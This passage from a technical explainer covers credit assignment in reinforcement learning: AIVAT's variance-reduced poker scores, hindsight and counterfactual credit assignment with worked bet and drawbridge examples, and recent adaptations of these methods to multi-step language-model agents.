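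Adjusting the value function after seeing the results is a worse problem, because the proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes a fixed value function. Kim and Sandholm tuned one on the Pluribus hands to minimise the variance of the corrected scores. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, although in poker one player's gain is another's loss. When they tuned for statistical significance instead, they got statistically significant evidence that every player had won and also that every player had lost. They recommend fixing the value function before looking at the evaluation data.

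Giving less weight to hands for which the value function is uncertain can introduce a small bias. With values learned on separate hands, this weighting lowered the standard error from 99 to 75, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. Simply counting chips had a standard error of 88, which was better than the unweighted version, so the weighted version needs about 27% fewer hands than counting chips.

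Errors in the split between skill and luck are harder to notice, because the parts add up to the return even when the value estimates are wrong. If a network estimates Q for the small bet at 0 instead of −2.5, a winning bet gets a skill of +2.17 and luck of +1. This makes a bad decision look good, although skill, luck and V(start) still add up to the return of 1.

A builder can check for this by averaging the luck term over held-out episodes, separately for each kind of action and situation. With the wrong estimate, the small bet's luck averages −2.5 instead of 0. The check should use observed returns where possible, because a value function that is wrong about later states can make the luck at an earlier step wrongly average zero.

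### Working backwards from the result

*Hindsight credit assignment* learns the same distribution as return-conditioned supervised learning, P(a | s, R), but uses it differently. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, train a network to predict which action preceded a given return. The agent never acts on this prediction. It serves only as a weight in the formula

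Q(s, a) = average over all episodes from s of R × P(a | s, R) / π(a | s),

where π is the policy that produced the episodes. The ratio is above 1 if the return makes the action more likely, and exactly 1 if it gives no information about the action. For the small bet, π is 1/3.

| Return | Share of episodes | P(small bet given the return) | Weight | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
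| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| −6 | 1/6 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| −15 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is −2.5, the bet's true average. An agent that acts on a request for 1 uses only the second row and ignores the losses in the third.

With exact probabilities, this is just another way to calculate an average. It may help during learning, because each episode can update the estimates for every action, including those the agent didn't take. Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a formula that calculates the advantage without a value function, by averaging (1 − π / P(a | s, R)) × R over the episodes that took the action. The formula requires that the action could have produced every return that occurs from that state. In the gambling game, a small bet never returns 5, so the formula gives −2 instead of −0.33.

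A second version of the method conditions on a later state instead of the return. If an action makes no difference to whether the agent reaches a state, the rewards at that state don't count towards the action's advantage. In a task where the first choice mattered only at the end and the rewards in between were random, this version handled the noise best. The return-based version did no better than an ordinary method, because it had to learn the distribution of the noise. In another task, where the relevant state was hidden, the state-based version failed but the return-based one still helped. All of these tasks were small diagnostic examples.

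*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to subtract the effect of luck that becomes visible only afterwards. In the paper's example, Alice plays a poor game of football but wins because a teammate she had never met is excellent. An ordinary algorithm would reinforce all of Alice's mistakes. The paper's method compares the result with the average result for a team that has such a teammate, so Alice gets little credit for the win.

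The method may use any hindsight information that is independent of the action. Suppose a harbour office records the drawbridge's position on every trip, whichever route the delivery robot takes. With the coin-tossing controller, the average return is 8 when the bridge is down and 3 when it is up. A bridge trip then scores 10 − 8 = +2 or 0 − 3 = −3. These scores average −0.5, the correct advantage, and vary half as much as the returns from bridge trips.

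Now suppose the only record is what the robot saw. It sees the drawbridge only if it goes that way, so the record reveals its choice. The average return is 10 after seeing a lowered bridge, 0 after seeing a raised one and 6 after seeing none. Each trip's return equals the average for its record, so every trip scores 0 and the robot learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the agent attributes the whole result to chance. To prevent it, they train one network to guess the action from the hindsight information and another to produce hindsight information that doesn't help the first one guess. ESPER instead removes information about luck.

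One test of the method used a grid world where the agent must pick up a key to earn 1 point at a door much later. In between, it collects apples worth either 1 or 10 points each, and this randomness obscures the effect of the key. An ordinary method needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. The counterfactual method learned much faster and also outperformed both versions of hindsight credit assignment. In a simpler task with almost no noise, however, it lost some performance, because its hindsight information still revealed a little about the action and it attributed part of the result to chance.

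### Hindsight for language-model agents

Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models that act over many steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the outcome into the model's prompt and uses the model's own probabilities for each action, instead of training a separate network to predict actions from outcomes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a method called C3 that estimates how an episode would have ended if a default action had replaced one of the agent's turns. A language model usually supplies this estimate, because rerunning the episode would take more compute. In another method, CriticSearch, a model rates each search query after reading the whole episode and the correct answer.

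A model that is given the outcome before it rates the steps is in the same position as Baron and Hershey's participants, and may rate a lucky step highly for the same reason they did. Unlike a calculated luck term, its ratings are not guaranteed to average out correctly.

*GraphHCA* (2026) avoids the extra prompt. It uses Bayes' rule to reduce the hindsight weight to the chance of success from the next state divided by the chance of success from the current one. This requires only one estimate per state, but the next state may depend on luck. If a return of at least 6 counts as a success, the coin-tossing delivery robot succeeds 75% of the time. A bridge trip gets a weight of 1/0.75 = 1.33 if the drawbridge is down, the same as a canal trip, and 0 if it is up. The bridge's weights average to the correct value of 0.67 only if training includes the failed trips.
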